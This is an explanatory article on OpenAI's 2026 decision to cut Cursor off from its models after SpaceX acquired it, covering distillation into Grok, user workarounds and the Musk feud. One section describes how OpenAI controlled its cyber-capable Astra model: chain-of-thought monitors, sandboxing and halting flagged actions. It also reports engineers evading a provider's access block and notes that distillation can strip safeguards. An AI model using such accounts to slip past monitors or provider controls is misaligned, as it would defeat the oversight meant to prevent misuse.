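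SpaceXAI gives the Cursor data less prominence, mentioning it only in a model card footnote as "supplemental training" on anonymised records of work in Cursor. But both companies confirm that Cursor data was already being used to train Grok, which is the point that matters most for OpenAI's argument. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, lists more anonymised Cursor data among the additions for the newer version.

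None of this proves that Grok learned from OpenAI's answers. Cursor could have removed them before handing over the data, and its announcement doesn't rule that out. SpaceXAI's disclosures don't settle the question either. In July xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) stated that the company made synthetic data, meaning training text written by AI, with its own models. The August version mentions unnamed "other models", but the question on the form also covers a company's own unreleased models, so SpaceXAI may have meant those. The form also asks about data that a company generated to train its model, whereas an answer that GPT-5.6 gave to a Cursor user would more naturally count as user data.

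Even an honest attempt to remove OpenAI's answers from the training data might have missed some. Sorting trillions of tokens by origin is difficult, and Cursor evidently made at least one mistake with its own code. It disclosed that an old copy of its source code had accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on Cursor's in-house test.

The volume of OpenAI answers may also have been small compared with everything else. If each of the 38 million answers in the example were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 38 billion tokens, less than 4% of a trillion. Their value to SpaceXAI would have depended on whether they were better than what Grok and Composer could already write.

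### Would the cutoff have stopped it?

Ending the supply would only partly have kept the models' answers from Cursor, because OpenAI intended to let developers go on using its models there with their own API keys. In a June 2026 version of its data overview, Cursor warned such users that "your requests will still go through our backend!" Cursor finishes writing the prompt on that backend. If its server then sends the prompt to OpenAI, the answer normally comes back to the same server. Developers who switched to their own keys would have paid OpenAI directly, but Cursor could still have seen both their requests and the answers.

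The cutoff would still have made distillation harder. Under the supply contract, Cursor, as the customer, could have sent OpenAI any number of prompts designed to draw out a particular skill. With only its users' keys, it would have been limited to what they happened to ask, unless it secretly ran requests at their expense. OpenAI also listed several features that could not use those keys, including Cursor's cloud agents and automations, which run tasks away from the developer's machine. Such sessions are probably among the most useful for training. But the cutoff would not have removed any answers Cursor had already stored.

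IDC also argued that direct accounts could make it easier for OpenAI to trace misuse and enforce its terms. When Cursor buys access for all its users, OpenAI has a contract with one very large customer and may not know which developer made a request. Developers who use their own keys each have an account that OpenAI can investigate or close separately. OpenAI could also keep more evidence about these developers' requests. Under Cursor's agreements, model makers generally did not store its users' data, but Cursor told users that these agreements did not apply to requests made with their own keys.

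This is a good answer to a developer who distils OpenAI's models through Cursor, but a much weaker one to copying by Cursor itself. Anthropic traced those distilling its models through repetitive prompts, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical details that led back to particular laboratories. If Cursor saved copies of real customers' sessions, OpenAI would see only thousands of unrelated people doing ordinary programming, so it would have to rely on an audit, a whistleblower or Cursor's word.

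An intermediary can also help a supplier enforce its rules, as Cursor apparently did for Anthropic. xAI employees were using Claude through Cursor until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* cites sources who said Cursor was pivotal in discovering this. To give similar help after August, Cursor would have had to report its own parent company.

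A cutoff at Cursor would also have left other routes to OpenAI's models open. The Decoder reported that xAI's engineers used personal accounts and another intermediary, Blackbox AI, after the January block. SpaceXAI could have tried the same, though it would probably have obtained fewer answers and run a greater risk of discovery.

### Astra and critical cyber capabilities

OpenAI's second reason in its notice was a "new level of accountability" for how people used Astra. Three weeks earlier, on 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger protection. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher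 than High, the level below.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary results and had not concluded that Astra could do either. It reached that conclusion on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), four days after the notice to SpaceX.

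Most of the controls in the August post applied inside OpenAI, and the post did not set out what companies like Cursor would have to do. OpenAI promised isolated test environments, restrictions on the networks and tools Astra could reach, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to run it. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Wherever Astra worked as an agent, automated monitors were to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and alert a security team that could interrupt it. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations, and was testing its safeguards more heavily to prepare for a release.

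OpenAI also did not explain in its notice why supplying Astra through Cursor would make the model harder to control. The likely reasons stem from Cursor's role as the harness, which runs the commands a model generates. In its own laboratory, OpenAI could restrict network access and confine commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, but Cursor and its users made those choices in Cursor's product. OpenAI would also have depended on Cursor to identify who was making a suspicious request and to block that person without disrupting other users.

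Some controls would have worked just as well through Cursor. OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls, so it can monitor Astra's reasoning and refuse requests no matter which product they come from. Cursor's privacy terms allowed model makers to scan for abuse and keep suspicious prompts for investigation, even with Privacy Mode on.

OpenAI's plans for the release relied on that kind of control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a user of ChatGPT or Codex might be asked to review an action that the safeguards had flagged, while a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI could therefore supply Astra to other companies' products without trusting them to judge flagged actions. This meant more interruptions, including for innocent users, because OpenAI expected some false alarms. It released the model two days later, on 3 September,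 and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI's advice to Cursor users also weakens the idea that it objected to intermediaries in general. On its help page, OpenAI suggested connecting Cursor to its models through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure or another gateway, which puts a second company between OpenAI and the developer. The page did not promise access to Astra by these routes, but OpenAI was willing to work through intermediaries it trusted. State of AI wrote that OpenAI could not audit SpaceX, but OpenAI did not mention audits in its notice. It mentioned only custom contracts and its doubt that SpaceX would honour one.

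Distillation would have made the safety problem worse. Anthropic argues that a model trained on another's outputs is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the distiller has no particular reason to copy refusals along with the abilities it wants. The argument is sound, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it. Grok 4.5 was already close to OpenAI's released models in cyberattack ability. It scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI reported that the public version refused most clearly harmful cyber requests. If a later Grok had picked up some of Astra's skill at finding unknown flaws, SpaceXAI would have decided which requests it refused, and OpenAI could not have monitored or stopped its use.

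## How much did Cursor depend on OpenAI's models?

Michael Truell, who ran Cursor, wrote on X the morning after OpenAI's notice that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, which suggests that OpenAI would be easy to replace. However, OpenAI reportedly estimated that Cursor brought it more than $1 billion a year, which may have been close to a third of what Cursor spent on delivering its service. Both shares could be right, since the first measures traffic and the second measures spending.

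### The 5% figure and its critics

Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of "user traffic" without defining the term, and concludes that the effect on Cursor could be limited. Many people on X found the number laughable, but their disbelief is weak evidence against it. Developers know mainly what they and their colleagues use, and those who argue about OpenAI online may well use its models more than most developers do.

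Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, made a better objection. He replied that nothing about revenue can be inferred from the volume of tokens, and asked Truell to show his calculation, according to *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (Drecksler, 2026). His claim is a little too strong, since OpenAI charges by the token and more tokens normally mean more money. But converting a share of tokens into a share of spending does require knowing the prices.

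Sottiaux evidently took "traffic" to mean tokens. Truell could also have meant requests, or the share of users who chose an OpenAI model. The invented numbers below show how much these measures can differ if the average request to an OpenAI model uses twice as many tokens and costs five times as much as a request to another model.

| Invented example | OpenAI's models | All other models | OpenAI's share |
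| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Tokens per request | 40,000 | 20,000 | |
| Total tokens | 200,000 | 1,900,000 | 9.5% |
| Cost per request | 40 cents | 8 cents | |
| Total spending | $2.00 | $7.60 | 21% |

In general, if *s* is OpenAI's share of requests and *r* is the cost of its average request divided by the cost of the average request to other models, its share of spending is

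$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)}$$

With *s* at 0.05 and *r* at 5, OpenAI's share of spending comes to about 21%. If its requests had cost the same as everyone else's, *r* would be 1 and its share of spending would also be 5%. If they had cost less, the share would be below 5%. So the 5% alone doesn't show that Truell was playing down Cursor's dependence.

A share of users could be even less informative, because a few people produce much of the code. Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026) reports from Cursor's data that the top 1% of users produce 46 times as much code as the median user. If 99 of 100 users produced the median amount, one produced 46 times as much, and only that one used OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have 1% of the users and 32% of the code.

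OpenAI's share also depends on whether Truell counted autocompletion, the suggestions that appear while a developer types. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, writes that Cursor uses its own specialised models for frequent operations such as completing and editing code. For example, if a developer triggers 80 of these operations and sends 20 requests to models from the picker, five of them to GPT-5.6, OpenAI handles 5% of all requests but 25% of those for which the developer chose a model. Truell's phrase "user traffic" might exclude autocompletion, in which case this explanation fails.

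It is also unclear whether Truell's figure includes requests that developers made with their own API keys. If it does, less than 5% of the traffic depended on the supply contract, and the own-key requests could have continued after a cutoff, as Reece noted in *More on Cursor* (2026). If it doesn't, OpenAI's models were more popular in Cursor than the figure suggests.

### The billion-dollar estimate

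The claim that OpenAI gave up a billion-dollar contract comes from a report by Maxwell Zeff in WIRED. According to Drecksler's summary of the report, OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualised revenue by the spring of 2026, and Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year. The figure was a rate of sales at one point in time, not an amount Cursor had agreed to pay, and OpenAI would not necessarily have received that much over the whole year.

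Cursor's annualised revenue was about $2.7 billion that spring, according to The Information. If OpenAI's estimate is right and consisted of payments from Cursor, Cursor paid OpenAI about 37 cents of every dollar it received from customers. Asplund estimated Cursor's gross margin at minus 20%, which would mean that delivering the service cost about $3.2 billion a year and that OpenAI's share of that cost was about 31%.

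A supplier with 5% of requests can receive 31% of the spending only if its average request costs about eight and a half times as much as the average request to other models. That is hard to believe if most of the other requests went to Claude, which is also expensive, but quite possible if they included huge numbers of cheap autocompletions.

The 31% is a rough estimate. The Information cites Cursor as a startup that records part of the cost of running its models as marketing. If Asplund's margin leaves that part out, Cursor's total bill was higher and OpenAI's share of it lower. OpenAI's estimate might also have included some revenue from developers who paid OpenAI directly.

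OpenAI's share may also have fallen between the spring and late August. In those months Cursor released Composer 2.5, then Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out, and Cursor had a strong reason to encourage its customers to use these models. A large drop in a few months would be surprising but possible, because developers can change models from one request to the next.

Truell wanted to reassure customers, and OpenAI had no reason to understate its importance to Cursor. Cursor could count all its traffic, while OpenAI knew what Cursor paid it but not how much work went to other suppliers. Most likely, Truell's 5% was accurate for some measure of volume in August, and OpenAI's share of Cursor's spending was considerably higher, perhaps 10% to 30%. That range is a guess, because neither company showed how it calculated its figure.

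### Cursor's earlier reliance on Anthropic

Through most of its growth, Cursor depended more on Anthropic than on OpenAI. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese-language history of the company by 鲍, cites an employee who said that Cursor's requests once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Drecksler (2026) cites a later, smaller figure from VentureBeat, which reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion in revenue Anthropic reached in 2025.

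Cursor's dependence on Anthropic was costly, and OpenAI offered a way to reduce it. Cursor offered GPT-5 the day it launched in August 2025, and Truell called the model "incredibly smart" on OpenAI's launch livestream. Dotan (2025) thought the timing might be fortunate, because Cursor was running up huge bills with Anthropic (*Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*).

If the WIRED figure is right, OpenAI had become a very large supplier by the following spring. The $1 billion would have been roughly comparable to what Cursor had been paying Anthropic in 2025, and possibly more, since part of VentureBeat's $1.2 billion came from Copilot. But Cursor was growing quickly, so its payments to Anthropic may have risen too. State of AI calls Claude the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, which is plausible given the history, but it cites no data for this.

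### The models that would have remained

Without OpenAI, Cursor's users could still have chosen among four main families of models. Anthropic supplied several versions of Claude, including Fable, Opus and Sonnet. Google supplied Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3.7 Flash. SpaceXAI supplied Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and Cursor had its own, Composer.

Composer was probably the best replacement for routine work. Sacra describes it as four times as fast as models of similar ability. 鲍 quotes a Cursor engineer, Lucas Garza, who said developers liked its speed and low price, especially as AI costs strained their teams' budgets. Composer 2.5, released in May, still used the open Chinese model Kimi as its base, though Cursor said it had done more than 85% of the work itself. Cursor had been promoting its own models for some time. *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his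 startup* (Bort, 2025) reported Cursor's claim that they generated more code than almost any other language models in the world, though a model can generate a lot of code by completing simple lines.

The prospects for Grok were less clear. IDC wrote on 3 September that Grok 4.6 had gained "meaningful adoption" in Cursor and that the industry underestimated it for coding. IDC published no usage figures to support this claim, and the model had been out for only a few weeks. Developers often try a new model once, particularly when it comes from the owner of the tool they use. IDC also acknowledged that Grok 4.6 lacked the reputation and track record of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

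Losing OpenAI would have left Anthropic and Google as Cursor's only major outside suppliers, and both sold competing coding tools. Sacra describes Cursor's arrangements with its suppliers as multi-year partnerships, but such a partnership did not necessarily guarantee supply. OpenAI had one too, and its contract let it leave when SpaceX bought Cursor. Whether Anthropic or Google had a similar right is unknown.

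Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its computing resources, sought to reassure Cursor's customers. He called Cursor a trusted partner and said Anthropic would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported. Anthropic had treated the coding tool Windsurf quite differently in 2025, when OpenAI was planning to buy it, but by August 2026 Anthropic was also renting computing power from SpaceX.

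Extra capacity mattered because a model's maker may slow or limit requests when it doesn't have enough chips to answer everyone. The number of additional requests would have been manageable. If all of OpenAI's 5% had moved to the other models in proportion to their existing use, each would have received about 5% more requests. The load could have been heavier if the requests were mostly long agent tasks and most went to Claude. Brown's pledge made that less of a problem, though the reports of it include no amount of capacity and no commitment to keep supplying Claude for a set period.

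### "Neutral infrastructure"

Truell's reply on X was friendlier than Musk's. He said Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first users and wrote that "we've trusted their platform to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He presumably meant that OpenAI should supply its models to anyone who paid and followed the rules.

Cursor had reasons to doubt this well before August. OpenAI had been selling Codex in competition with it for more than a year, and their contract contained the change-of-control clause, which Cursor knew about, or should have, when it agreed to the purchase. Truell's complaint is fairer as a description of how the two companies had worked together for nearly four years, when OpenAI kept supplying Cursor even as Cursor increasingly competed with it.

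Truell also said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's models mattered much to Cursor, because talks take little effort and a company that sells a choice of models has reason to keep even a small supplier. Truell could sincerely have believed both that Cursor would manage without OpenAI and that it would be better off with it.

### How serious would the loss have been?

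The immediate damage would probably have been modest. Channel Insider noted that having other suppliers made Cursor less vulnerable than many products built on a single model. State of AI expected the change to matter little to most teams, because 95% of the work already went to models other than OpenAI's.

Losing an expensive supplier could have improved Cursor's finances for a while. In the invented example above, moving the five OpenAI requests to models that cost 8 cents would cut the bill from $9.60 to $8.00, about 17%. That would have been a real saving for a company that spent more on its service than it charged, provided the customers stayed. The most important unknown is how many would have left. A developer who used GPT-5.6 for one difficult task a week might account for very little of the traffic and still cancel a subscription over losing the model.

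IDC was more worried about Cursor's long-term position. It argued that having fewer of the leading models built in would weaken Cursor against its competitors, strengthen Codex and make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic. Subscribers could have kept using some OpenAI models with their own API keys, but without the selection, billing and routing of requests that Cursor handled for them.

The argument about Anthropic is persuasive even if OpenAI's share was 5%. A buyer with two strong suppliers can threaten to move work from one to the other, which helps keep prices down even if it buys little from the second. Without OpenAI, Cursor could only have threatened to move work to Gemini, Grok or Composer. Anthropic, which also sold Claude Code to the same developers, would have known how much Cursor needed Claude.

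Truell's figure also covered only the models Cursor already had, and OpenAI had said it would not supply Astra to Cursor. If Astra had proved clearly better at programming than the alternatives, the share of developers who wanted an OpenAI model could have risen well above 5%. Cursor would almost certainly have survived with SpaceX's money and computing power. But persuading developers that one subscription gave them the best model for each job would have been harder, and would have become harder still with every new OpenAI model Cursor missed.

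## What did users stand to lose, and what could they use instead?

Cursor's users kept the OpenAI models they already had, because the cutoff never took place. But the GPT-6 models were very probably missing from Cursor's model picker from early September, when competing tools got them, until 2 December. If OpenAI had stopped the supply in November, developers could still have used its models for most work on their own computers, but tasks that ran on Cursor's servers would have needed another company's models.

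### OpenAI's three alternatives

The first option on OpenAI's help page was for developers to use their own API key. The developer opens an API account with OpenAI, sets up payment, creates a key and pastes it into Cursor's settings. The developer can then choose an OpenAI model in Chat or Agent, Cursor's features for answering questions about code and carrying out tasks. OpenAI bills the developer for each token. A ChatGPT subscription doesn't cover this, so someone who already paid for both ChatGPT and Cursor would have received a third bill.

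Developers who switched to their own OpenAI key would have paid the same price per token. Cursor charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the same prices. But Cursor's plans include an allowance for other companies' models, and requests made with a developer's own key can't draw on it. Suppose a coding session reads a million new tokens, rereads four million from earlier rounds at the reduced price of $0.40 per million, and writes 100,000. It costs $4.00 + $1.60 + $2.00 = $7.60 either way. Under the supply contract, the allowance might have covered that, but a developer using their own key would have paid OpenAI $7.60 on top of the Cursor subscription.

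According to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*, team and enterprise customers also pay Cursor 25 cents per million tokens for all but the cheapest outside models, even when they use their own key. That adds about $1.28 to the session above.

OpenAI also suggested using a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from various makers and charges for their use. It named Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, and said that others such as OpenRouter might work. The customer sets up an OpenAI model in the gateway account, then enters the gateway's address and an access code in Cursor. This is most convenient for companies that already buy computing from Amazon or Microsoft, because the charges appear on their existing bill. But the gateway must be reachable from the internet, as LiteLLM, a maker of gateway software, points out in its guide. The requests come from Cursor's servers, not the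 developer's machine, so a company that keeps its gateway on an internal network would have had to open it to outside traffic.

The remaining option was the Codex extension, which runs in a panel inside Cursor. Developers sign in with a ChatGPT subscription or an API key, so this was probably the cheapest choice for those who already had a suitable subscription. However, the extension replaces Cursor's agent as well as the model, so they would have been using Cursor mainly as a text editor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* suggested that this could still be the better long-term solution for developers who wanted OpenAI's latest models.

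### Which features the alternatives reached

None of the three options covered everything Cursor does. The table follows OpenAI's list of limits, and its last column shows what each feature would have run on after a cutoff.

| Feature | Own OpenAI key | Gateway | Codex extension | After a cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Chat and Agent | Yes | Yes | No, but Codex has its own agent | OpenAI models through a key or gateway, or other models |
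| Tab completion | No | No | No | Cursor's own models, as before |
| Auto (Cursor chooses the model) | No | No | No | The remaining models |
| Cloud and background agents | No | No | No | Other companies' models or Cursor's own |
| Automations | No | No | No | Other companies' models or Cursor's own |
| Command line | No | No | No | Other companies' models or Cursor's own |
| Cursor's API and SDK (for building on Cursor) | No | No | No | Other companies' models or Cursor's own |

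The row for Tab, Cursor's autocompletion, overstates the loss, because Tab already ran on Cursor's own models. Gear Live (2026) called the own-key workaround thin partly because it didn't cover autocompletion, but Tab had no OpenAI model to replace.

Developers couldn't use their own API keys with cloud agents because of how Cursor handles keys. In the forum thread *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents*, a Cursor employee explained that the company never stores a user's key. The editor attaches the key to each request, and Cursor discards it afterwards. A cloud agent may keep calling a model for hours after the developer has closed the editor, which then can't supply the key. Cursor could have supported these agents by storing keys, but that would have made its servers a more attractive target for thieves.

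Auto would have kept working, though perhaps not as well. In mid-November, Cursor's *Available models* recommended GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 for the router behind Auto's more advanced modes. It warned that blocking either model would make the router's choices worse and that blocking both would switch the router off. Without GPT-5.5, the router would have depended on Claude Opus 5 unless Cursor changed the rule. Cursor normally hides which model the router has picked, so some people who used OpenAI's models this way might not have known they had lost them.

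By November, users on Cursor's Free and Plus plans had no OpenAI models to lose, because those plans included only Composer and Grok. Customers needed a more expensive plan to choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Faults in the workarounds

Complaints on Cursor's forum suggest that the alternatives were less reliable than OpenAI's instructions imply. People rarely post on a support forum when everything works, so the threads can't show how common the problems were. But several of the problems would have affected anyone who followed the instructions.

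One of these problems was intentional. Cursor refuses to run Composer or Grok while an OpenAI key is switched on. A user complained about this in the summer of 2026, in *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. Cursor's staff replied that the company's own models run on its infrastructure, so it can't serve them through an OpenAI key. They suggested a command that turns the key on and off quickly, and said they had logged a request to remove the restriction but had no date for it. LiteLLM's guide describes the same refusal when a customer connects through the Azure setting, so the restriction probably still applied in the autumn. Developers using Cursor's normal supply can switch from GPT-5.6 for a difficult task to Composer for an easy one from the menu, but those using their own key would have needed an extra step for each switch.

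Cursor seems to have fixed a more serious problem. In *With custom model api key get request error*, from around the end of 2025, its staff confirmed that no GPT-5 model worked with a user's own API key, because Cursor sent requests in an older format that those models did not accept. By April 2026 a request for GPT-5.5 did get through to OpenAI, which refused it only because the user's account had run out of credit (*Non-Auto Models Not Working*).

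It is less clear whether GPT-5.6, the newest OpenAI family in Cursor, worked with a user's own key. In July a user reported in *This model does not support custom API* that Cursor rejected GPT-5.6 as soon as he had entered his key. But in *GPT-5.6 models do not work*, a slightly older version of Cursor applied a user's own settings and sent GPT-5.6 Sol requests to the address the user had entered, a Chinese company's gateway. The failure in July may therefore have been a temporary bug or a mistake in one person's setup. In late November Cursor's instructions still limited OpenAI keys to "non-reasoning" models, which would rule out GPT-5.6 Sol, but the April request suggests that this wording was out of date.

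Gateways also had problems. In September Amux, which sells a gateway, listed GPT models as failing in Cursor. It said Cursor sent requests in OpenAI's newer format even to gateways that expected the older one. If that is right, the change that made users' own keys work directly with OpenAI may have broken some gateways.

The Codex extension could also be out of date. Cursor installs extensions from Open VSX, a public catalogue that sometimes gets new versions later than Microsoft's does. In July a user found that the extension offered nothing newer than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6. In *Cannot use GPT 5.6 extension on cursor IDE*, Cursor's staff advised him to download the newer version from Microsoft's catalogue and install it by hand.

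### One developer after a cutoff

A developer might fix bugs on her laptop with GPT-5.6 Sol, have a cloud agent rewrite old tests overnight with the same model, and accept Tab's suggestions as she types.

For the bugs, she could have entered her own OpenAI key and kept using the same model in the same Agent panel. She would have paid OpenAI for each session and had to turn the key off whenever she wanted Composer. If her employer relied on Cursor's no-storage agreements, they would not have covered her own key. Cursor advised using its built-in models in that case, but after a cutoff those would not have included OpenAI's.

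Her overnight job would have needed a different model, probably Claude. She might have had to check the first few results closely, because instructions that work well with one model can work less well with another. Her key would have made no difference to the job, even if she left it switched on. One user with an Anthropic key complained in *Cursor not respecting BYOK in Cloud Agents* that Cursor was still billing him for the cloud agents. Tab would have worked exactly as before.

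She could have taken much of her setup with her if she had left Cursor altogether. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, noted that source code, tests, prompts and instruction files stored with a project are fairly easy to use with another tool. Automations built in Cursor and whatever Cursor remembers about an account are much harder to move. So the people with the most to lose were those who had built the most on Cursor's servers, where OpenAI's alternatives did not work.

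### Three months without GPT-6

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow within days. On 4 September, GitHub (2026) announced that subscribers to the higher plans of Copilot, a competitor to Cursor, could select Astra in its model picker. Amazon's cloud business began offering the model on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI later added cheaper models to the family, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes as nearly as good as Astra for complex work.

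The newest OpenAI models in Cursor were apparently still the three versions of GPT-5.6 added in July, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI had said in August that it would withhold future models. On 12 November, Cursor's help page on available models recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for complex tasks and mentioned no GPT-6 model, though it was not a complete list. *GPT-6 Astra, read closely* (2026), by the small AI security firm Dreamers and updated on 1 November, listed OpenAI's own products, its API, Azure and Bedrock as the places to get Astra. OpenAI's announcement of the new agreement on 2 December presented Astra as something the agreement would bring to the tool. According to Constantin, Grok Build announced the same day that it now had the entire GPT-6 family.

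If so, Cursor's users got Astra 89 days after Copilot's users did. That is a long delay for a product that sells a choice of the best models. A year earlier, Cursor had offered GPT-5 on its release day.

For most programming, though, they probably didn't miss much. Dreamers compared Astra's published scores with those of its strongest competitors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done through typed commands, Astra scored 57.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a coding index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.1 and Astra scored 67.0. Cursor's users could choose Opus 5 throughout. Astra was also expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the $7.60 session would have cost $19 if Astra had used the same number of tokens. Still, these scores are averages, and some developers will have had problems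 that Astra could solve and Claude could not.

Determined users could probably still use Astra in Cursor, provided Cursor accepted the names of models it did not offer itself. In the spring it often rejected them, even when users supplied both the key and the gateway, according to several complaints in *Cursor is blocking all custom models*. By the summer it accepted at least some of these names. The same error message appeared in *Custom models blocked again?*, but only because an update had cleared the user's key. In September ByteFuture, another gateway company, published instructions for adding Astra to Cursor by typing in its full name, and wrote that this worked. ByteFuture wanted to sell access, so its guide is weaker evidence than an independent test. Even if the method worked, it covered only local work, and users of cloud agents could not use Astra in Cursor.

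### Did users leave?

There is no good evidence that users or companies left Cursor because of the notice. Most had little reason to hurry, since their existing models still worked, and Tom's Guide told readers that many of them didn't need to change anything yet. A developer who wanted Astra could also use Codex or Copilot for difficult tasks without cancelling Cursor. Cursor would have lost some business that way, but the developer would still have been counted as a customer.

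By about 30 August, OpenAI's announcement on X had 13.8 million views and 3,100 replies, according to Popular AI. Truell's response had only 5.65 million views but slightly more likes, 23,700 against 21,500. That suggests some sympathy for Cursor, although SpaceX owns X, whose users may be unusually well disposed towards Musk's companies.

OpenAI also risked annoying developers. Manton Reece (2026), a software developer, wrote on the night of the announcement that the decision "sort of makes sense" given the hostility between OpenAI and Musk. But he found the announcement confusing and expected it to "burn some goodwill" at a time when OpenAI was getting along well with developers.

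## Was the decision about trust, competition or the feud with Musk?

Distrust of SpaceX best explains OpenAI's decision, but that distrust was partly about competition, because the main danger was that SpaceX would use OpenAI's models to improve Grok. A wish to win Cursor's users for Codex explains less, because OpenAI kept supplying GitHub Copilot, which also competes with Codex. Musk's feud with OpenAI's leaders probably made them less willing to take a risk on SpaceX, but it did not prevent a new agreement in December.

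### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI said the decision was about trust. It wrote that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that one of them now owned Cursor. If this was the real reason, OpenAI should have been content to supply Cursor until the sale, and most anxious to keep its newest model from SpaceX afterwards. It should also have been willing to keep supplying Cursor if SpaceX accepted strict enough terms.

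IDC put more weight on competition. OpenAI designs the way Codex plans tasks, selects files and runs code to suit its own models. Cursor was a leading alternative for developers who wanted the same models in a good harness. If Cursor no longer had them, those developers would have had more reason to choose Codex, and IDC thought this helped explain why OpenAI would give up Cursor's payments. If IDC was right, OpenAI should also have wanted to keep its best models from other competing tools, whoever owned them.

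Much of the press treated the decision as part of the feud. Shah and Kalia called it a further escalation of the rivalry between Altman and Musk, and The News International's *OpenAI-Cursor clash widens as Altman-Musk feud heats up* (2026) described it as the latest flashpoint in a long-running war. But the decision could have escalated the feud without being caused by it, and neither report cites anyone at OpenAI who gave the feud as the reason. If the feud was the reason, one would expect OpenAI to have treated SpaceX worse than another company with a similar record, and a settlement to have been unlikely while the two sides were still fighting.

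### Musk's reply and his lawsuit

Musk replied on X early on Saturday 29 August, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. "I couldn't care less," he wrote, calling Altman and Brockman "untrustworthy" and saying they "stole an open source nonprofit". He also used the nicknames "Scam Altman" and "Greg Stockman", according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应OpenAI断供Cursor* (2026), a Chinese report that translates the post. He did not respond to the charge that his companies had broken contracts.

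Musk had already made this accusation in April, when the trial of his lawsuit began. He wrote then that the same two men "stole a charity. Full stop." (Business Today, 2026).

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI that benefits humanity. Two years later the founders discussed a for-profit arm, which could raise much more money. According to OpenAI's account, summarised by Sherwood News, Musk wanted to own 50% to 60% of the for-profit arm and be its chief executive. He left the board in 2018.

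Musk and OpenAI disagree about why he left the organisation. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had proposed a for-profit company with equal shares for the founders, which he thought unfair, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk left because he could not control the organisation.

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and brought a federal case that August. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked for $150 billion, which would have gone to a charitable trust, and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed, according to Michigan Public (2026).

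Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first count and 5 August 2022 for the second, according to The American Bazaar. Those dates are exactly three and two years before he filed the federal case. For the third count, the date was 14 November 2021.

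The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, PBS reported. She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft, an early investor, had helped OpenAI betray its mission.

The Decoder (2026) found from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had stolen anything from the nonprofit. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. In late August, The Free Press Journal reported only that he had said he would.

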